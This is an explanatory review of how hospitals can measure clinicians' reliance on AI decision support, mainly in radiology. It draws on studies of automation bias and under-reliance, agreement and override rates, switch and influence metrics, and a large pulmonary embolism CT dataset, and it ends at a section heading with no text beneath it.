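# Monitoring clinicians' reliance on AI decision support through feedback and case review

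## What is monitored, and why checking the AI alone is not enough

AI decision support is software that gives a clinician a finding, score, alert or recommendation while the clinician keeps the final decision. Radiology has the most such software. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices with US clearance as of December 2024, 777 of them for radiology. After installation, a hospital can measure the software's accuracy. It can also measure reliance, which is how much a clinician's decision depends on the AI's output, but this is harder.

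Suppose a chest X-ray contains a small nodule, partly hidden behind the collarbone. The AI marks nothing, the radiologist signs a normal report, and nine months later a CT scan shows a cancer. A check of the AI alone will record one missed nodule. It can't establish whether the radiologist would have missed the nodule anyway or noticed a faint shadow and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it, since the image, the AI output and the signed report would look the same in both cases. The first case would tell the department about a difficult image and a limited tool, while the second would mean that the tool had made a competent reader worse.

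### How the output reaches the clinician

What a hospital can reconstruct afterwards depends on when the AI's output appears. The narrative review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes several arrangements in use or under study.

The AI's marks or confidence scores often appear while the radiologist is reading. The hospital keeps the AI output and the final report but has no record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the output, which makes it hard to study reliance.

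Other systems show the AI's output only after the clinician has finished an unaided reading. If the software saves that first opinion, any later change to it is fairly direct evidence of reliance. Breast screening uses a version of this on a large scale. Two people read the mammogram, and if neither sees a reason to recall the woman but the AI flags the images, an arbitrator reviews them. A prospective study of this workflow in routine screening found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. Because the human decision comes before the AI flag, the screening service can see which recalls the flag prompted.

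AI can also sort the queue, moving scans with a suspected emergency to the top. The records of this use are mostly timestamps. In one clinical deployment, reprioritising CT scans for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries) cut the mean turnaround for positive scans from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. But positive scans that the software leaves at the bottom may be delayed. A simulation with chest X-rays found that the longest waits could grow unless the system had a safeguard against long waits. A place at the top of the list also hints to the radiologist, before they read the scan, that the AI suspects an emergency.

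Finally, the AI can run in the background. Language-processing software compares the radiologist's report with the AI's findings and raises an alert only when they differ. The log holds the original report, the alert and any correction. If neither the AI nor the radiologist reports a finding that was present (a joint miss), the log holds no alert because the two agree.

The record also depends on local practice. Chow and colleagues point out that in the United States one radiologist usually reads a mammogram, typically with computer-aided detection, while two readers are more common in Europe. A European log is therefore more likely than an American one to contain a second human opinion to compare with the first.

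### The four outcomes

Judging a decision requires establishing what the patient actually had. The best available account of that is the reference standard, which may be a biopsy, a later scan or the verdict of an expert panel. Each decision then falls into one of four cells.

| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician departs from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
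| **AI wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance thus means following the AI when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, including leaving out a finding because the AI did not flag it, as may have happened with the nodule. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right. An override is any recorded decision that differs from the AI's output, regardless of which was correct.

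Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, and it leads to over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that research in aviation and task monitoring found that people both overlooked problems a system had failed to flag and acted on incorrect advice. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

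The table is hard to fill in from a log, because its columns separate following the AI from departing from it, while a log shows only whether the two answers match. A radiologist who spotted a fracture before the AI marked it agrees with the AI without relying on it. If the AI misses a nodule that the radiologist would have missed anyway, the case is counted as over-reliance even though the match is a coincidence. Where there are more than two possible answers, a clinician can also depart from a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong answer.

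Even so, a department learns more from the cells than from an agreement rate. In a reader study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, consultants and junior residents agreed with the AI at similar rates (84.1% and 81.4%), but the AI was right more often when it disagreed with junior residents. It was right in 560 (67%) of their 838 discordant readings, compared with 174 (55%) of the consultants' 319. The consultants were right in the other 145, and a rule telling everyone to defer to the AI more often would have overturned many of their correct readings.

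### Sensitivity, specificity and the combined result

A few standard terms describe how often an AI or a clinician is right. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have cancer, and the AI flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 healthy patients. The 2 cancers it missed are false negatives, and the 9 healthy patients it flagged are false positives. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who are flagged, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who are not flagged, here 81 of 90, or 90%.

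In the same example, a radiologist working alone also finds 8 of the 10 cancers. The AI misses patients A and B, and she misses patients C and D. If she keeps her own findings on A and B and accepts the AI's marks on C and D, she finds all 10. If she follows the AI on every patient, or ignores it entirely, she finds 8. If she drops her findings on A and B because the AI did not mark them, and dismisses its marks on C and D as false alarms, she finds 6. The AI's sensitivity is 80% in all four cases.

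Trials can directly measure how well clinicians and AI perform together. MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women in breast screening, compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These results come from one national programme using one AI system, and a hospital that uses the same product differently cannot assume it will match them.

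### When the model is sound and the use is not, and the reverse

Monitoring covers both whether the model's outputs are still accurate and what clinicians do with them. New scanners, changed imaging protocols or a different mix of patients can all make the outputs less accurate. Good results in one kind of monitoring are only weak evidence of good results in the other.

In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, physicians got almost no benefit from a capable model. Fifty physicians worked through written cases with conventional resources, and half of them also had GPT-4, a large language model (LLM, software that generates text in answer to questions). The median diagnostic score was 76% with the model and 74% without. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, so an audit of the model alone would have rated it excellent. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained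 so little from it, but Goh and colleagues offered possible explanations, including poor prompting and the dismissal of correct suggestions.

Monitoring only how clinicians respond to the AI is not enough either, as the Epic Sepsis Model shows. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, its sensitivity was 33%, meaning it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false positives. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see these rates. A ward could have responded promptly and sensibly to every alert, and its response log would not have revealed the episodes the model missed.

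*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform designed to keep these questions separate. It tracks the incoming images, the AI's outputs and the rate at which readers accept those outputs as separate series. The researchers tried it on stored chest X-rays at two NHS trusts, with four readers at each, over ten sessions in three months. Acceptance stayed flat at one site. At the other it started at about 70% and rose with each session, to roughly 83% by the tenth according to their fitted model. The readers there may have learned that the tool deserved trust, or they may have stopped checking it. The researchers could not tell which because they had no reference standard. They also could not examine how the AI had behaved at that site, because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they extracted it too late.

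Even a department with plenty of engineers may record little about how clinicians use its AI. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built for its own radiologists and that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team has automated alerts for technical failures and dashboards for changes in the data. When one algorithm's weekly run count fell to zero, the team traced the problem to a renamed scan series. Yet radiologists record an accept, rework or reject decision for only four of the 17. Specialists review and correct the output of another four, and the department captures no formal interaction for the rest. Run counts overstate use because they include results nobody opens, while click counts miss radiologists who read a result without clicking. Many of these tools outline or measure anatomy, so a missing click matters less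 than it would for a tool that suggests diagnoses.

### Evidence that both errors occur

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes the best-known demonstration of over-reliance in radiology, a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. The first ten were all correct, to build the readers' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

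Experience helped, but even the most senior readers were wrong more often than right on those cases. The figures are a poor guide to how often this happens in clinical practice, because no real AI produced the suggestions, nearly a third of them were wrong (far above the error rate of systems in clinical use), and no patient depended on the answer. Readers can also be misled when the AI fails to flag a cancer. In a small 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, readers' median sensitivity on cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI.

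Training clinicians to question AI is an obvious remedy, and a more recent trial studied physicians who had such training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendations. Half were offered the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

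Mean diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, although they did not have to. Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, but it does show that the training was not enough to protect this group. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 AI-trained physicians, found that displaying the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case raised scores by 7.6 points.

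Some of this may have little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

The fullest evidence of under-reliance comes from a chest X-ray experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, hired 180 radiologists to read 324 past cases, with and without an AI's probabilities for each disease and with and without the patient's clinical history. A panel of five specialists set the reference standard. The AI was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better on average by copying it. Yet access to the AI did not improve accuracy on average, and it added about 4% to the reading time.

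The radiologists had not ignored the AI: their estimates moved towards its predictions. To see how far they moved, the researchers compared them with a reader who combines evidence correctly, using an equation of this form:

log-odds with AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds without AI)

The evidence term is the logarithm of how many times more likely the AI's output is when the disease is present than when it is absent. A reader who combines the two sources correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. Automation bias here means that *b* is larger than *d*, while what the researchers call automation neglect means that *b* is smaller. Their preferred estimates were 0.29 for *b* and 1.10 for *d*.

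A weight of about 0.3 makes a large difference. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's output is eight times more likely if the disease is present than if it is absent. Correct updating would raise her estimate to 67%. If she instead gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.3 and her own evidence full weight, her estimate rises only to 32%.

In this model, underweighting the AI's prediction cannot by itself make a decision worse, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues found cases where the AI did make decisions worse, which they attribute mainly to radiologists treating its prediction as independent of their own reading. Both came from the same image, so the radiologists counted part of the evidence twice. The AI helped when the radiologist was unsure, but did harm when the radiologist was already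 nearly certain that the disease was absent or when the AI's own prediction was in the uncertain middle range.

Surveys of working radiologists also suggest under-reliance, though less firmly. Of 65 teleradiologists asked about a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain, 50.8% said they trusted it when it agreed with them, and 3.1%, or two people, when it conflicted with their first impression (*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*). A tool cannot correct clinicians who believe it only when it agrees with them. But only 32.3% thought the tool identified most haemorrhages correctly, and if it did not, much of the respondents' distrust was appropriate.

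The same clinicians can make both errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), LLM assistance raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came with a citation that the physicians judged to support it, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without a citation, but resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. A department that monitored only average accuracy would have seen the improvement but missed both errors.

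We don't know how often any of this harms patients. Sánchez concludes that the studies justify monitoring but "do not establish the frequency, size or persistence of harm in routine practice". Most of the studies used written cases or test sets with far more AI errors than a clinic would see. The lack of strong evidence of harm is only mildly reassuring, because researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm.

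### What radiology departments do now

Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not yet monitoring AI, because many of their projects were still in early validation. The sample is small and more than two years old. It also leans towards enthusiasts, since the researchers sought out people with experience of or an interest in AI, so ordinary departments were, if anything, probably monitoring AI less. In an earlier survey, from 2022, 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

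Participants who had a monitoring method mostly compared AI results with radiology reports by hand, after the fact. Only one described using language-processing software to extract diagnoses from the reports. Some departments let radiologists save discrepant cases to a folder or scan a QR code that opened a feedback form. The most common complaint was about time, and one participant had done the work unpaid. Another said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring.

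Several participants distrusted the on-screen buttons radiologists use to agree or disagree with the AI. Not all radiologists click them, and one participant said "you often click the errors rather than the normals". An accuracy figure based on those clicks would make the AI look worse than it is and would reflect the habits of the radiologists who had time to click.

Comparing the AI's output with the radiologist's report works reasonably well during validation, if the radiologists wrote their reports without seeing that output. Once the tool is live, the reports are no longer independent of the AI. If a radiologist follows a wrong suggestion, the report will match the AI's output, and the audit will count the AI as correct.

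## Agreement, overrides and appropriate reliance

Most hospitals that use AI decision support already store the AI's output and the clinician's final decision. Those two records are enough to calculate an agreement rate:

agreement rate = cases where the final decision matches the AI's output ÷ all cases with an AI output

The mismatches are overrides. Positive and negative outputs need separate override rates, because dismissing a flag and reporting something the AI did not flag carry different risks:

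override rate for positive outputs = AI-positive cases that the clinician reports as negative ÷ all AI-positive cases

override rate for negative outputs = AI-negative cases that the clinician reports as positive ÷ all AI-negative cases

None of these measures needs a reference standard, so a department can have the figures within days. The "left in red" rate from primary care in Kenya is the share of visits that end with the AI's most serious warning unresolved, and it doesn't need a reference standard either.

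### One agreement rate, two very different readers

Suppose 1,000 scans include 100 true cases, and the AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 90 of the true cases and misses 10. Of the 900 healthy patients, it clears 855 and wrongly flags 45. It is therefore right 945 times and wrong 55 times. Three readers review the same scans with the AI's output in view.

| Reader | Agreement with the AI | AI errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Reader's own errors |
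|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is always right | 94.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts every AI error and rejects 55 correct outputs | 94.5% | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Always agrees | 100% | 55 | 0 | 55 |

Measuring rejected flags and added findings separately may not expose the poor reader either. The perfect reader rejects 45 of the 135 flags (33%) and adds a finding to 10 of the 865 negative scans (1.2%). The poor reader could also reject 45 flags and add 10 findings, but be wrong every time. Both override rates would match the perfect reader's, and each reader would issue 100 positive reports, but the poor reader would find only 45 of the 100 true cases.

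For a yes-or-no finding, the number of errors depends on three counts:

reader's errors = AI errors + overrides − (2 × correct overrides)

Each correct override removes one of the AI's errors, and each mistaken one adds a new error. A reader therefore makes fewer errors than someone who always agrees only if more than half of their overrides are correct. (This treats a missed embolism and a false alarm as equally bad, which no clinician would.)

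Agreement rates can still show that a reader has made errors if the department knows how accurate the AI is on its own patients. In this example, a reader who agrees 99% of the time has overridden 10 outputs, and so must have accepted at least 45 of the 55 AI errors. A reader who agrees 85% of the time has overridden 150 outputs, including at least 95 correct ones. An agreement rate equal to the AI's accuracy is the least informative, although it looks the healthiest, because the reader could have made anywhere from 0 to 110 errors.

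If nobody has measured the AI's local accuracy, the agreement rate can show that clinicians' behaviour has changed or that sites differ, but not which site is doing better.

### What a recorded first opinion adds

Since a first decision that already matches the advice reveals nothing about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers look at the cases where the two start apart. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports agreement alongside a switch rate:

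switch rate = first decisions that differed from the AI and then changed to match it ÷ all first decisions that differed from the AI

To calculate this, the software has to save the clinician's decision before it displays the AI's output. The switch rate shows how often clinicians give way, but not whether they should have. Two further rates, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2022, bring in the reference standard:

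relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

Appropriate reliance requires both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance to be high. A clinician who always defers to the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who never defers scores the reverse.

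| Measure | AI output | Final decision | First opinion | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Needed | Needed | | |
| Override rates | Needed | Needed | | |
| Switch rate | Needed | Needed | Needed | |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist records a first opinion on each of the same 1,000 scans. She is wrong on 80. The AI is right on 60 of those, and she corrects her answer on 24 of the 60, so her relative AI reliance is 40%. On another 35 scans, she is right and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer on 28 and changes it on 7, so her relative self-reliance is 80%. If she changes no other answers, her errors fall from 80 to 63.

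Her final agreement rate is 93.6%, or 936 scans. She had reached the same answer as the AI on 905 of those before she saw its output. The AI changed her decision only on the other 31, and 7 of those changes were for the worse.

A thousand scans yielded only 60 and 35 cases for the two rates, so one clinician's figures are noisy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses first opinions for another purpose, to calculate how well an ideal combination of the human's and the AI's information would perform. This gives an upper limit to compare the actual result with.

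Researchers have not agreed on terms for describing reliance on AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists three sets of terms in current use. When a clinician starts out wrong and then follows correct advice, this is called "appropriate reliance" in one set, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found the field still fragmented. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the measures have been tested far more on lay volunteers than on clinicians.

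In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) obtained first opinions by asking 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches without AI. The experts repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on view. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review had found in other specialties. The two-week gap makes experts less likely to remember their first answers. But some people will change an estimate after two weeks even without AI, and such a change counts as an effect of the AI if the new answer is wrong in the AI's direction.

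When the decision is a number, matching is too crude a test, and researchers use the weight of advice instead:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, where 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk in which the average was about 0.54, compared with about 0.3 in research on advice generally. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's, and it can't show whether moving was wise. In the pathology experiment, experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. They did not abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did abandon one, they ended up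 further from the truth.

### The influence metrics

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, combined many of these measures in one framework and added their own. They applied it to four earlier studies, which by their count included 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. In every study, the clinician answered first, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. In most of the studies, the AI was simulated and its accuracy was set in advance. One study of endoscopy videos accounted for 274 of the clinicians and about 12,000 of the decisions, so the pooled results are mostly about endoscopy.

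Across all four studies, clinicians changed their answer after 8% of recommendations. The "dominance orientation", which is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by all changes, was 0.38, so about 69% of the changes were corrections and 31% were new errors.

The influence index compares agreement before and after the advice:

influence index = chance-adjusted agreement of the final decision with the AI − chance-adjusted agreement of the first decision with the AI

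"Chance-adjusted" means the calculation discounts matches that two readers would produce by luck. An index of zero means clinicians agreed with the AI no more after seeing its advice than before.

In one of the studies, 12 radiologists classified 120 knee MRI scans, and in another, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays. Final agreement with the AI was almost the same, at 71% for the radiologists and 72% for the orthopaedists. But the radiologists changed their answers 6% of the time and the orthopaedists 24%, and the influence index was about zero for MRI and 0.27 for X-ray. A dashboard that tracked only agreement would have shown two similar groups, even though the radiologists were hardly using the tool. The exact values deserve some caution because the X-ray study is tiny and the paper's breakdown of the MRI study by type of user gives indices of 0.03 to 0.18, which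 are hard to reconcile with an overall figure of zero.

Two more metrics are odds ratios. The one for automation bias compares the odds of giving up a right first answer after wrong advice with the odds of keeping it, and the one for self-anchoring compares the odds of rejecting right advice with the odds of accepting it. The MRI radiologists scored 0.02 for automation bias and 6.94 for self-anchoring, so their problem was under-reliance. Campagner and colleagues take a value near or below 1 as no significant sign of the bias. This threshold is lenient, because the radiologist in the worked example would pass easily, with a score of about 0.24 for automation bias, even though wrong advice led her to give up 7 of 35 right answers.

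The framework's appropriate influence score is positive when clinicians relied on the AI more appropriately than chance would predict. It was negative for MRI (−0.59), X-ray (−0.22) and endoscopy (−0.05), and barely positive for a study of heart tracings (0.04). These low scores depend on two debatable choices. The chance model assumes that the clinician's and the AI's decisions are independent, which is unlikely when both come from the same image. And when a clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician's confidence rises afterwards, so a radiologist who was already fully confident cannot be counted as relying appropriately.

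The influence index and the direction of changes are probably the most useful parts for a hospital. Both require first opinions, and the direction of changes also requires a reference standard, so a department is more likely to calculate them in an occasional test session than from its daily log.

### Tracking agreement without a reference standard

A department that has data only on how often clinicians agree with the AI can still monitor that rate for changes, as Luis and colleagues did at two NHS trusts. In each of ten sessions, a reader accepted or rejected the AI's output on 18 chest X-rays. Accepting meant agreeing with every finding the AI listed, so a tool that lists more findings will tend to have a lower acceptance rate.

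The researchers plotted each reader's decisions on a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small departures from an expected rate so that a slow drift becomes visible:

new total = old total + (1 if the reader accepts, 0 if not) − expected acceptance rate

At the second trust, the expected acceptance rate was 0.70, the pooled baseline for its four readers. Each acceptance therefore adds 0.30 to a reader's line on the chart, and each rejection subtracts 0.70. Accepting 16 of 18 X-rays in a session raises the line by 3.4, while accepting 10 lowers it by 2.6. If a reader keeps accepting at the expected rate, the line stays near zero, with some random variation. The chart's curved control limits allow for that variation, so a line that crosses them suggests a lasting change in behaviour.

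No reader at either trust crossed the limits. At the trust where acceptance had risen, one reader's line climbed close to the upper limit, another's fell steadily, and the other two showed no lasting trend. In a regression across the same four readers, however, the odds of acceptance rose by about 8% per session (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 15%). The average gave a clearer signal than any single chart, but it did not show that one reader was moving in the opposite direction.

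The charts are not very sensitive with only 180 cases. Chance alone gives the total a standard deviation of about 6, and a reader whose acceptance rate jumped from 70% to 85% for the last three sessions would raise the total by only about 8.

The paper's abstract describes the rising agreement as "suggesting evolving automation bias", but the rise could also reflect well-founded trust. The readers whose agreement rose were senior trainees who fitted the sessions around clinical and on-call work, while those whose agreement stayed flat were experienced reporting radiographers with time set aside. The trainees may have checked less because they were tired, but they may also have had more to learn about the tool. The X-rays also varied between sessions, and nobody had graded their difficulty.

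A rising line is therefore a reason to check a sample of the reader's recent cases against a reference standard, but a poor basis for telling the reader that they have become biased.

### The pulmonary embolism study

The same question arises on a much larger scale in records from routine care. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, taken from 2012 to 2024 at eight sites of one academic health system. In total, 389 radiologists signed the reports. The sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022, and AI results exist for 53,880 of the scans.

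When the AI detected an embolism, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert with the key image and a heat map. Other scans kept their place and got a grey marker. The median radiologist had already opened 99.7% of the flagged scans when the alert arrived, so some of the agreement must come from radiologists who had seen the clot themselves.

The average radiologist agreed with the AI in 84% of cases when it flagged an embolism and in 97% when it did not. The paper concludes that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones, but the low prevalence of embolism weakens the evidence for this. Only about one scan in ten contained an embolism, and when disease is uncommon, false flags make up a much larger share of positive outputs than missed cases do of negative ones. The perfect reader in the 1,000-scan example overrides 33% of flags and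 1.2% of negative outputs without favouring either. In the hospital data, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common. Radiologists rejected a flag in 1.74% of all scans (about 940) and reported an embolism that the AI had not flagged in 1.57% (about 850).

Radiologists rejected about 30% of flags in the first year. The rate fell to about 12% by the second year, then roughly levelled off. The pattern was similar for emergency department scans alone. Over the same years, the average override rate for negative outputs stayed at 2% to 3%.

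Rejection rates varied widely between radiologists throughout. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of flags to rejecting none. At the 95th percentile, the rejection rate started at around 65%, fell to 30% by the second year and rose to about 50% by the fifth. Some of this spread is noise, since the 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read only 300 between them, or less than one flag each at the average flag rate. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.037), and it was one of many that the researchers tested. Years of experience made no clear difference.

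The vendor's software also recorded whether a radiologist hovered the cursor over the AI's key image before signing the report. The researchers divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this.

| Average share of flags hovered over | Agreement when the AI flagged an embolism |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 80.9% |
| 17.8% | 87.7% |
| 26.3% | 90.9% |
| 44.5% | 80.8% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists disagree with the tool in two ways. Those who rarely hover may be bypassing it, while those who hover most may be inspecting its evidence and finding reasons to reject its flags. This is plausible, and it would mean that two radiologists with the same override rate could need opposite advice. But the analysis compares averages for different radiologists, so it can't show that inspecting a particular flag made anyone more likely to reject it. A radiologist can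 also look at the key image without moving the cursor over it. The software logged every hover as lasting exactly one minute, so the data can't show how long anyone looked.

Follow-up scans gave a partial check on whether the radiologist or the AI had been correct. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had reported an embolism on the first scan and the AI had not, both readings of the second scan were negative in 54% of cases, only the radiologist's was positive in 31%, and both were positive in 15%. Where the radiologist had rejected an AI flag on the first scan, both readings of the second were negative in 65% of cases and both were positive in 31%.

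Based on the percentages, these groups contained only about 48 and 26 patients. A clear second scan also doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both detected an embolism on the first scan, both detected one again in only 36% of repeat scans, presumably because treatment had worked in many of the others. It is more worrying that 31% of rejected flags, about eight patients, were followed by a repeat scan on which both detected an embolism. These could be embolisms that the radiologist had wrongly dismissed, or new clots that formed between scans.

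### Learning or growing automation bias?

The fall from 30% to 12% has the same two possible explanations as the rising acceptance at the NHS trust. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have checked the flags less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention both and add a third, that worry about liability for a missed embolism may push radiologists to accept flags regardless of their own judgement.

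Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 flags are correct. Each row of the table is consistent with the hospital's recorded rejection rates.

| | Correct flags rejected (of 900) | Wrong flags rejected (of 100) | All flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Second year, after learning | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Second year, with less checking | 84 | 36 | 120 |

The radiologists still catch 90 of the 100 wrong flags with learning, but only 36 with less checking. Total errors on flagged scans fall from 220 to 40 with learning and to 148 with less checking, because most of the flags are correct. A department's accuracy could therefore improve while automation bias grew.

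The result also depends on how often the flags are right. If two-thirds were correct, as in the 1,000-scan example, a perfect reader would reject a third of them. The first-year rejection rate of 30% would then be about right, and a rate of 12% would mean radiologists were accepting at least 21 wrong flags in every 100. The study has no independent reference standard, so the share of flags that were correct is unknown.

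If radiologists had begun to defer to the AI in general, they should also have overridden fewer of its negative outputs, but the average rate of these overrides barely changed. That is some evidence against growing automation bias. However, the rate was only 2% to 3%, so it had little room to fall, and it did fall among radiologists in the middle of the range.

The researchers saw no discernible change in the diagnosis rate. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans over the whole period, and if that share was constant, the drop in rejections should have added nearly two embolism diagnoses per 100 scans. The diagnosis rate varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could have hidden a rise of that size. The flags may also have become more accurate, leaving fewer to reject. The vendor improved the interface during these years, though the paper describes the core function as unchanged. The group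 of radiologists was changing too, and newcomers may have been more willing to accept flags.

Better data could separate these explanations. The most useful step would be to have an expert panel review a random sample of each year's flagged scans, both accepted and rejected, without seeing the AI's output or the original report. The department could then count how many wrong flags radiologists accepted each year. A rise would point to automation bias, while a fall only in rejections of correct flags would point to learning. Recording radiologists' opinions before the alert appeared would show how many of the accepted flags had changed their minds. A log of software versions and thresholds would show whether the AI had changed, and following the same radiologists from the day their site began using it would remove the effect of turnover. None of this requires a trial, but the panel's time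 is expensive, and few departments will do it for thousands of scans. A few hundred flags from each year would probably be enough to distinguish the two second-year patterns in the table, provided the sample contained enough wrong flags.

### What clinicians report and what they do

Asking clinicians how they use the AI takes much less work. In the teleradiology survey about a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain, only 4 of 65 radiologists (6.2%) agreed that they examined a scan less thoroughly after the AI had labelled it negative. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* warns against treating this as a measure of behaviour, because people may be reluctant to admit it even anonymously. Radiologists may also not notice that they search an image for slightly less time after a reassuring label.

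Only 3.1% of respondents trusted the AI over their first impression, but the pooled figures from Campagner and colleagues imply that clinicians in their experiments switched to the AI's answer in roughly a quarter of the cases where they had first disagreed with it. The comparison is loose because the tools and specialties were different, and a radiologist can change an answer after a second look without trusting the AI. Still, it suggests that asking clinicians about trust is a poor substitute for measuring how often they switch. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, people's own ratings of their reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation.

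In *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program*, Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) analysed 61,704 head CT scans, using the radiologist's report as the reference standard. The logs for the brain haemorrhage tool cannot show whether radiologists read scans less carefully after a negative result, because any bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed would count as a correct negative.

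Surveys can reveal things that a log of outputs and reports leaves out. About a third of the teleradiologists (32.3%) felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI, which somewhat supports the liability explanation for falling override rates. Seven complained that the AI's result was sometimes late or unavailable when they dictated their report. A result that arrives after the report cannot have influenced it, so a department that calculates agreement without checking timestamps will count some of these cases as reliance.

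## Viewing time, eye movements and tests without AI

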